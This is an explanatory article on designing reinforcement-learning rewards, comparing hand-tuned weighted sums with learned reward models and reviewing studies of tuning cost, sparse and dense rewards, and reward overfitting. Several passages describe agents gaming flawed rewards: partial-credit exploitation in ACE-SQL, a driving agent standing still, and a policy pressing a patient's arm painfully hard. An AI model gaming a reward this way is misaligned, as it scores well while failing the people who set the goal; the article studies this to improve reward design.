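# Hand-designed reward functions and learned reward models: what each costs to tune

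## What a reward function is and what it costs to get one right

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, walking robots, traffic-light controllers and language models. The system receives only a number for how well things went, not a list of correct actions. The rule that produces this number is called the reward function, and somebody has to write it. Roy, Girgis and colleagues call human-designed reward functions a serious obstacle to the reliable use of reinforcement learning in industry, because they so often lead to unforeseen behaviour (*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

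### The learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the process with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature (the state), turns the heater on or off (the action) and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The room then warms or cools, and the next step begins. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. At first it is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. The training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward, and after many attempts the heater goes on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A training run is one complete course of this learning, with one fixed reward function and one set of settings.

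A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a thermostat trajectory with rewards 1, 0, 1 has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, while one with rewards 0, 1, 1 has a return of 1.71, although the room spent two steps at the right temperature in both. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the trajectories the policy might produce.

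Because training maximises a sum of rewards, a small reward at every step can outweigh a large one that comes once. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward of 0.1 at every step forever is worth as much as a single immediate reward of 10. The discount factor therefore changes what a reward function encourages. In theory it is part of the task, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that practitioners choose it much as they choose any other training setting.

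### Sparse and dense rewards

The most faithful reward seems to be the task metric itself, the measure of success that people care about. That metric is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse, meaning that most of what the system does receives no reward. A dense reward gives feedback on most steps, for instance by adding reward for each metre of progress towards a goal.

A sparse reward is hard to learn from because an untrained policy may never earn it. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) describes a system that searches for short quantum circuits, where success means turning a given matrix into the identity matrix. An untrained model would have no chance of succeeding, so every early episode would end with a reward of 0, leaving no differences between attempts to learn from. The designers instead based the reward at each step on how many matrix entries still differed from the identity.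 Once the model could solve the problem, they added a second phase of training with a 0-or-1 reward for success, and the combination did better than the per-step reward alone.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, worked out how bad the slowdown can get. In their model an agent moves towards a target and earns a high reward only if it stops very close by. Let d be the distance between the target and the point where the untrained agent tends to stop, measured in widths of the rewarded region (which the agent's own random exploration effectively enlarges). When d is large, learning time grows roughly as

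e^(d²/2) / d²

so an agent that starts five widths away needs nearly sixty times as long as one that starts four widths away. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent can move. It hardly depends on the number of steps in the episode. A reward that merely arrives late does much less harm: the agent first learns to reach the target and straightens its path afterwards. That second half of the result needs some caution, since the equations follow the average update and leave out the random noise of real training, which tends to grow with the length of the task. Vastola and Rajan also found that widely varying conditions from one episode to the next can soften the slowdown from exponential to polynomial.

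*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows the same dependence on early success in video-generating models trained on puzzles with a 0-or-1 reward. On mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle about joining dots with paths, it began at 2.4% and ended at 2.5%. Partial credit for getting some of the structure right gave the model something to learn from before full solutions became frequent. If an agent can succeed without partial credit, a dense reward may only speed up learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared dense and sparse rewards for an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. The agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same performance by the end.

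Dense reward terms can also cause problems. A robot rewarded for being near the exit of a maze can get stuck against a wall with the exit on the other side. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that distance-based rewards make learning easier but may create artificial local optima or bias the policy towards worse strategies. *ACE-SQL* (2026) reports an example from a system that translates questions into database queries, in which one component selects the relevant columns. A sparse reward for selecting exactly the right set improved that component by 2.7 points. A dense reward with partial credit improved it by only 0.8 points and left the full system 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning, possibly because incomplete selections now earned enough reward to be worth making. If so, this was reward hacking, which means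 scoring highly on the reward while failing at what its designer wanted.

Such comparisons are easy to misread, though. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent with a sparse reward scored 68% and one with a dense reward scored 54%, but the paper attributes 70% of that gap to the sparse run's learning rate, which was three times as high. In all these cases, the starting model already succeeded fairly often or had already learned from worked examples. The argument for dense terms remains strong for a policy that starts from scratch.

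### Adding signals into one number

Once a designer wants more than one thing, the reward has to combine several signals, where a signal is one measured quantity such as speed, energy use or queue length. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, describe the weighted sum as the most common way to do it:

r = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + wₙ·zₙ

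Here each z is a signal and each w is its reward weight, which is negative for things the designer wants less of. Writing the terms and adjusting the weights by hand is called reward engineering.

A delivery robot's reward function might use three signals: progress, energy and collisions. The designer gives progress a weight of 1 and subtracts 0.5 for each unit of energy and some amount w for each collision.

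| | Progress | Energy | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Trip B | 12 | 8 | 1 | 12 − 4 − w = 8 − w |

Trip B earns the higher reward whenever w is below 1. A designer who sets the collision weight to 0.5, thinking that penalty is large enough, has written a reward function that favors hitting something. The designer can't tell this from the weight alone, because it depends on how much extra progress a collision allows. In a real task, the designer usually finds that out only after training.

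The right value for one weight also depends on the others. If the energy weight is e instead of 0.5, trip B wins whenever the collision weight w is below 2 − 2e. Suppose the designer chooses w = 1.2, which is safe at e = 0.5 because trip A scores 7 and trip B scores 6.8. Later the robot seems too timid, so the designer halves the energy weight to 0.25. Trip A now scores 8.5 and trip B scores 8.8, so the trip with the collision wins again even though the collision weight hasn't changed.

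Real rewards have more terms than this. Bukharin and colleagues give an example from earlier research on traffic lights. It subtracts 0.5 times each of the queue length, the waiting time and the delay, 0.25 times the number of emergency stops, and 1 times the number of light changes, then adds the number of vehicles that get through. The signals come in different units, so recording waiting time in minutes instead of seconds would shrink its term sixtyfold. They are also correlated, since a longer queue generally means a longer wait, and Bukharin and colleagues note that designers must therefore tune several weights at once. According to Roy and colleagues, the agent ignores a requirement if its weight is too low, and the requirement distracts the agent from the task if its weight is too high.

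### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Instead of choosing the weights, a designer can try to learn the reward from judgements about behaviour. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict reward from data such as human comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses the case where the environment provides no reward, but a person can compare two short stretches of behaviour and say which is better. The system should learn what the person wants from as few comparisons as possible.

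To turn comparisons into numbers, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depend on the difference between their returns, R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal returns give 50%. Returns of 2 and 1 give 73%, as do returns of 102 and 101, because only the difference counts, so the model's zero point is arbitrary. Doubling returns of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability to 88%, so the model's scale reflects how consistently people judge.

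Training adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the network predicts returns of 2 and 1 and the person preferred the first trajectory, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person preferred the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training changes the network more to fit that choice. In HERON, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, the network assigns a reward to each step, and the formula uses the discounted sum of these rewards over the trajectory. For language models, Lambert explains, the network usually scores a whole response at once, without discounting.

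Comparing the robot's two trips can replace choosing the collision weight, w, by hand. With the energy weight kept at its original 0.5, trip A scores w − 1 more than trip B. If people prefer trip A 73% of the time, the formula gives a difference of 1, so w is 2. People still have to watch the trips, and one pair would rarely be enough, because a network with many adjustable parameters needs comparisons across the whole range of behaviour it will have to score.

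### Tuning cost and training overhead

The tuning cost of a reward is the human hours, training runs and labels that a project uses before the reward is good enough. There is no fixed rate for trading one of these against another. A laboratory with idle computers and one busy engineer will want to save hours, while a start-up with a single graphics card will want to save runs.

Reward designers spend their hours on a loop that Roy and colleagues break into four steps: describe the behaviour, write a reward function for it, train a policy, and check whether the policy behaves as described. Usually it does not at first, and the designer repeats the steps, mostly by trial and error. Booth and colleagues observed experts in one-hour sessions on a small grid-world task and found that they tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

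Each pass also uses at least one training run, and the time a run takes varies widely. In the grid world, training one agent with a deep neural network took 3 to 11 minutes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) presents a recipe that trains a walking policy for a humanoid robot in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card, a job that can otherwise take several hours. Even short runs add up when there are many weights to set. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each penalty weight, which meant 7 runs for one weight, 49 for two and 343 for three. At 15 minutes a run, 343 runs would occupy a single card for about 86 hours.

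Labels are the judgements a learned reward needs, such as which of two trajectories a person preferred. They also take people's time, but generally that of paid annotators, and the cost grows with the number of comparisons. For language models, Lambert estimates that the data budgets many open research groups could not afford were roughly $100,000 to $1 million.

Training overhead is the extra computing time that a method adds to every training run. Bukharin and colleagues measured it separately from tuning effort. HERON, which learns a reward from a designer's ranking of the signals, made training take 25% longer on average than a hand-weighted reward. Searching for the weights automatically, with no prior knowledge of their order, took 5 to 15 times as many tuning iterations as HERON. If HERON needed ten runs, its overhead would bring the total to the equivalent of 12.5 ordinary runs, compared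 with 50 to 150 for the search. HERON has less of an advantage for a team that already has good weights and only needs to retrain its policy every week, because the team has no search to avoid and each run would still take 25% longer.

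## Setting reward weights by hand

Most designers set reward weights by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in research on self-driving cars. For eight publications, researchers described by correspondence how they had designed the reward. In every case, they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or signals by hand until the trained policy satisfied them. The usual name for this loop is iterative reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that some researchers call it "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks.

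### The procedure

A designer starts by listing the signals that will go into the reward. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, counted 6 to 14 reward terms in five earlier controllers for legged robots. The hand-weighted reward they built for comparison had 12. One term rewarded the robot for following speed commands, and the others covered matters such as joint torque, foot slippage and contact between the robot's body and the ground.

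The next step is to normalise the signals by dividing each one by its typical size. Suppose a delivery robot usually covers 10 metres and uses 6,000 joules on a trip. With equal weights, energy would dominate the reward. Dividing progress by 10 and energy by 6,000 brings both close to 1, so the weights start to reflect how much the designer cares about each signal rather than the units it is measured in.

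However, a term's typical size changes as the policy learns and differs between robots. Kim and colleagues tuned their twelve-term reward for a robot called Raibo, then used the same weights to train ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They adjusted the torque weight for the difference in mass, but ANYmal C still followed speed commands poorly and held its joints far from the intended posture. The term that had controlled Raibo's posture was too small to control ANYmal C's.

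Once the signals are on similar scales, the designer chooses starting weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the main signal can have a weight of 1. Each remaining weight is then the amount of the main signal the designer would trade for one unit of the other signal. If the main signal is progress in metres, a designer who would give up five metres to avoid one collision should set the collision weight to 5 (before any normalising).

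The designer then trains a policy and watches what it does, but video alone can mislead. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched recordings of trained policies and rated whether they had completed the task. On simple robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.36 on tasks that involved helping a patient and 0.26 on tasks for humanoid robots. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so it helps to log every signal separately as well.

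Finally, the designer revises the reward and trains again, though it isn't always clear what to revise. Roy and colleagues point out that current training algorithms can't guarantee the best policy for a given reward, so a correct reward function can still produce bad behaviour. A designer who sees a robot stumble may raise a weight that was fine, when the cause was an unlucky training run.

### Nine passes on a walking robot

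Kim and colleagues published a log of this process for a simple simulated example. A four-legged robot had to trot forward at more than 1 metre per second while using little torque. The starting reward contained only speed and torque, and the robot learned to move fast enough. But its body kept touching the ground or itself, its feet slipped, and it didn't trot. The engineer added a penalty for each problem in turn and adjusted the penalty's weight.

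| Pass | Weight changed | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | body contact = 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 2 | body contact = 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | body contact = 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 4 | foot slip = 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 5 | foot slip = 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
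| 6 | foot slip = 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 | foot slip = 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 8 | gait = 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 9 | gait = 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The speed reward should be high and the other three measurements low. In pass 6 the slip penalty became so large that the robot stopped moving well, and the engineer had to reduce it. The gait penalty then slightly reversed the earlier gains, with slippage rising from 0.09 to 0.12 and the speed reward falling from 0.92 to 0.87 between passes 7 and 9.

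Tuning the weights may be somewhat easier than it looks from the log, which Kim and colleagues wrote to make the case for constraints. In five of the nine passes the new weight was too low, and an engineer who had normalised the signals first might have skipped several of those passes. But normalising wouldn't have removed the conflict between slippage and speed, and this was a small problem with only three penalties to add.

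### What each pass costs

For a real robot, one pass can take a day or more. Kim and colleagues trained their full walking controllers in two stages on one RTX 3070 graphics card. The first policy, which used information available only in simulation, took about 24 hours to train. A second policy then took 8 hours to learn to imitate the first using the robot's own sensors. Nine passes through the first stage alone would take about nine days. Kim and colleagues say that reward engineering for legged robots "often takes several months", but this is a general estimate, not a measurement.

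Training a walking policy has become much faster since then. With the 15-minute recipe from 2025, nine passes would take a little over two hours of computing, and most of the remaining effort would be the engineer's attention. Training still takes much longer in other fields. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) simulates how people move their arms when they use buttons, keyboards and joysticks. Its agent controls 26 muscles, and testing one change to the reward can take 12 to 72 hours, so nine passes would take between four and a half days and almost four weeks.

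Those figures assume one run per pass. Selder and colleagues at first trained each reward function seven times, from different starting values of the network, to guard against lucky and unlucky runs. They cut the number of repeats when they saw that the results varied little. A designer who needs repeats has to buy more computers or wait several times as long.

### Why a systematic search grows so fast

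A designer with enough computers might try to avoid guesswork by testing every combination of weights on a grid. Roy and colleagues did this for an agent that had to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting as many as three other requirements. These were to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off the lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had a penalty with its own weight, and the researchers tried seven values per weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained each policy for 3 million steps, then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

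With only the marker requirement, all seven runs produced policies that looked at the marker often enough, and many of these also navigated well. Adding the lava requirement raised the number of runs to 49, of which only two produced policies that met both requirements and navigated well. None of the 343 runs with all three requirements produced a policy that met them all and navigated well.

Every value of one weight needs testing with every value of the others, so n weights with seven values each need 7ⁿ runs. Tuning three weights one at a time would take only 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 runs, but it would work reliably only if the best value of each weight did not depend on the others. This condition did not hold for the delivery robot, because halving the energy weight made a previously safe collision weight too low.

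For a reward with eight weights, a designer can fix one and search over the other seven. Trying seven values for each gives 7⁷ = 823,543 combinations. At 15 minutes a run, testing them all on a single graphics card would take more than 23 years.

Few people would tune weights by searching a full grid, which makes hand-tuning look worse than it is. Someone who tried Roy and colleagues' 49 combinations in random order would find one of the two good ones after about 17 runs on average, and an experienced designer should do better. The 343 failures also don't prove that no good weights exist. Each combination was run only once, and a good one may have fallen between neighbouring grid values, which differed by a factor of about two. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search can make tuning somewhat easier. Their results are stronger evidence that tuning gets harder as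 requirements are added, since the share of successful runs fell with each one.

### Checking weights without training

Much of the time and computation in hand-tuning goes into training policies to find out whether the weights are any good. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a way to check the weights against recorded behaviour instead. An expert watches pairs of recorded trajectories and picks the better one in each. A computer can then add up the reward along each trajectory under any set of weights and compare the totals with the expert's choices. This takes almost no time, so the designer gets feedback after every adjustment.

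The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns this comparison into a score between −1 and 1. It is a form of Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for measuring how well two rankings agree:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the expert. Without ties, the score is (P − Q) / (P + Q), so weights that match the expert on 12 of 15 pairs score (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. In the delivery-robot example, a collision weight of 0.5 ranks the trip with the collision first, so the pair counts toward Q if the expert prefers the safe trip.

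Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The default weights differ so much in scale that equal weights don't work. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of them. All participants could see the return of each trajectory under their current weights, and six also saw the alignment score.

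The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final weights, using five runs per reward function. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the score and in 20% when the designer had not. Participants who saw the score also reported a 30% lower mental workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group. The score therefore improved the final reward function much more than it shortened the work. Both groups saved more time by not having to train an agent between adjustments. Even with 15-minute training runs, 44 adjustments would have meant 11 hours of waiting.

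The sample is very small. The five people without the score had an average success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four rewards almost never. If one more person had succeeded, the average would have doubled to about 0.40. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but a larger study could easily find a different gap.

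The score also depends on the expert's stated preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), an earlier paper on the same measure, warns that it can mislead designers if those preferences don't reflect what the expert really wants. A perfect score covers only the recorded trajectories, and a trained policy may still earn reward in a way that none of them show, so the designer eventually has to train a policy and watch it. The expert's comparisons also take work to collect, and once a project has them it can use them to learn the reward directly, as Muslimani and colleagues go on to do with a method called Soft-TAC.

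### Designing for several environments

A reward usually has to work in more than one place, and a change that fixes a robot's behaviour in one room can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined the results. Their method treats each reward as evidence about one true set of weights that applies everywhere. It assumes that designers make mistakes but tend to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the environment in front of them:

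P(chosen weights, given the true weights) ∝ e^(β·R)

Here R is the return of the behaviour that the chosen weights produce, calculated with the true weights, and β represents the designer's reliability. Multiplying these probabilities across environments shows which true weights best explain all the designer's choices. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible weights.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who tuned rewards for five small grid worlds, and with 60 people who set four weights for a robot arm moving around a person and a vase. Designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than finding one reward for all the environments. The combined reward also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

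The time saving depends on the problem, and averaged 25.7% in follow-up studies that varied the grid worlds. With three, seven or nine environments, the difference in time wasn't statistically significant. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When all five were present, people had to balance every weight in every environment, so splitting up the work helped little.

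Real projects may save less. The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, but a working designer has to decide that too. The combining step also needs the best behaviour for many sets of weights. That is manageable with a motion planner, which computes a path directly, but in reinforcement learning each set would need its own training run.

Designers also have to think of environments in which their weights might fail. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use a program to do part of this work. The designer gives it weights that work in the environments tried so far. The program uses them to estimate which true weights are still plausible, then proposes the environment that should narrow those down most. This tends to be an edge case for the current reward, such as an awkward arrangement of cars and obstacles on a road. The designer revises the weights,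 and the process repeats.

He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, it improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments faster than picking environments at random or by difficulty. The method can reveal failures before the car is on the road, though it doesn't remove any step of the tuning loop. It needs a good simulator and a wide range of test environments. If road conditions differ drastically from all of those environments, the designer will still discover some failures only once the car is on the road.

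### When the weights matter little

Some rewards work with almost any sensible weights. Selder and colleagues trained more than 500 policies for a simulated arm to test how much the weights mattered. In one task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button with a penalty for distance from it, and some versions also penalised effort.

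Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% accuracy. A weight of 0.25 was too low, and the agent usually approached the button without pressing it properly. Larger bonuses slowed learning, with training taking 12 million steps to converge at a weight of 8, 17 million at 50 and 24 million at 100. A designer could still have been wrong by a factor of ten and ended up with a working policy. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made little difference to accuracy either.

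The likely reason is that these two terms hardly compete. Moving towards the button reduces the distance penalty and also brings the bonus closer. An effort penalty works against both, because keeping still takes the least effort. Once Selder and colleagues added one, the weights started to matter. Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce accuracy, depending on how the penalty measured effort. Above 10, three of the four kinds of effort penalty left the agent unable to complete the task or able to press only the nearest button. A very small effort weight also led to more failed attempts at the red button in an earlier study of 60 policies, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues' *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025).

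Roy and colleagues' grid fits this explanation. Looking at the marker barely interfered with reaching the goal, so any of the seven weights was enough to meet that requirement. Avoiding lava often meant giving up a shorter route, and good combinations of weights became rare once that requirement was added.

The right weight also depends on how often the agent can collect the reward. In another of Selder and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to keep its fingertip on a moving target and earned the bonus at every step it succeeded. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the agent less accurate, probably because the repeated bonuses added up and outweighed the distance term.

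Selder and colleagues therefore advise designers to start with a distance term and a completion bonus, and to add an effort penalty only if the movements are unstable. They recommend raising the bonus if the agent reaches the target but doesn't finish the task, and lowering it if training is too slow. They tried this advice on a typing task with a bonus weight of 30, and the agent's error rate fell below 10% after 2 million training steps. An earlier method needed 5 million steps and two stages of training to reach that level.

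All of these tasks had one clear goal and few terms. Poorly chosen weights do much more harm when a walking robot has to balance speed, slippage, gait and energy. Two extra training runs can help show whether a weight matters, one with the weight ten times larger and one with it ten times smaller. If the behaviour hardly changes, the designer can leave that weight alone and use the remaining runs to tune the others.

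## How hand-tuned rewards go wrong

A hand-tuned reward can satisfy its designer and still have one of two faults. An overfitted reward works only with the algorithm and settings used to tune it. An invalid reward is maximised by a policy other than the one the designer intended, so better training brings the agent closer to the wrong behaviour.

An invalid reward and an overfitted reward can both leave a trained policy doing badly on the task metric. To tell them apart, a designer can record a trajectory that does the task well and compare its return with the policy's. If the policy's return is higher, the reward is invalid. If the good trajectory's return is higher, the reward ranks that pair correctly, and training failed to find the better behaviour. An overfitted reward may cause no visible problems until someone changes the algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor.

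### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Booth and colleagues measured both faults in a task small enough for a computer to work out the best policy. An agent moves around a 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 grid, with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. On each of an episode's 200 steps, it moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

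The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst arrives and walk back. The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers define it, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

The values [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduce the task metric exactly. Most designers change them to give the agent hints, for example by adding some reward for not being thirsty.

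### Rewards that suit one setup

Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1, then discarded the combinations that obviously made staying at the water the best choice. For each of the remaining 5,196 reward functions, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. They ranked the reward functions by the number of steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed one setting, retrained the agents and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

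| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that a reward function that beats another under one setting has only a 56% chance of beating it under the other. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. In 1,000 further runs with a discount factor of 0.8, agents were fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the range was 5,000 to 20,000.

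The researchers also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. These take much longer to train, so the researchers used only 107 reward functions, all written by experts and valid in easy layouts. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], DDQN agents were fed for an average of 232,055 of a million training steps, and A2C agents for 107 steps. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric, so none of the experts' hints improved on it.

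These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise alone pushes a rank correlation towards zero, although the reruns confirmed that the largest gaps were real. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so some of these rewards may have been invalid in one setting rather than overfitted to the other. But the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, and tau was still only 0.11 when it changed.

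*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) similarly found that the best distance weight varied strongly with the training settings, while the best velocity weights varied less.

Simulated driving gives a clearer example. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained some agents with Roach, a popular reward that adds up terms for speed, position and orientation, and others with a simple reward based on how much of the route the car completes. They then quadrupled the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps used in each policy update. The table gives driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for infractions, averaged over five training runs.

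| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

A team would have chosen Roach with the smaller mini-batch but rejected it with the larger one. With the larger mini-batch, the Roach agent got stuck standing still on many routes, which earned it good position and orientation rewards. It was just starting to accelerate when training ended, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. The simple reward allowed the researchers to use much larger mini-batches and train for 300 million steps, and the score rose to 64.

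### What thirty experts submitted

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. All had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, and each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 by 6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a smaller one.

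Participant 25, an expert, submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], reasoning that it is best to be fed and not thirsty, worst to be hungry and thirsty, and more important to avoid thirst than hunger. This ranking of states is sensible because a thirsty agent can't eat, but an agent maximizing these rewards does best by drinking forever.

To see why, take the hardest layout of the small grid, where the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that sets out for the food has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty. If it does get there, it can eat for ten steps on average before thirst arrives. Without discounting, the trip earns:

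| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

If drinking at every step keeps thirst away, an agent that stays at the water earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7 in the same time. Under the task metric, the agent would earn 10 for the trip and nothing for staying. Participant 25 had scored how good each state was without considering how many steps the agent could spend in it.

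Changing the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't fix this reward. Staying would then earn 0, but a successful trip would earn −0.35 because of the long walk back, and unsuccessful trips would earn even less. Participant 23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" and that a negative one for being hungry and thirsty made it worse, but submitted a reward with both, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0].

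A flawed reward can still produce the intended behavior in an easy layout. With the food three steps away, a successful trip under participant 25's reward earns 6.85 in 17 steps, while drinking for the same number of steps earns 5.1. Booth and colleagues therefore computed the best policy for every submitted reward in every layout. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the intended performance. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts had submitted an invalid reward.

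The transcripts suggest a cause. Of the 30 experts, 83% described the reward as a score for how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. Almost all (97%) added hints to the task metric, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone.

Overfitting was common too. The researchers retrained agents on all the rewards each participant had tried, using three algorithms with standard settings. They counted a final reward as overfitted if an earlier one clearly beat it with at least one of the algorithms. This happened for 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid in the easy layout. Participant 20 had tried a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps, then submitted one that kept them fed for 1,031. The threshold for a clear win was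 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, so the 15 may include mild cases.

The study used one gridworld and one-hour sessions, and all but one of the participants were students. Working engineers have more time, but their tasks are harder and often have no agreed metric to check a reward against. The study's definition of overfitting also treats setups as independent, but an expert who has tried a reward with one algorithm will probably keep that algorithm and change its settings next.

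Later studies found that practitioners have trouble spotting these faults by reading a reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. When they saw only the reward values and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time on average, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. When they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, they picked the better reward 93% of the time on average.

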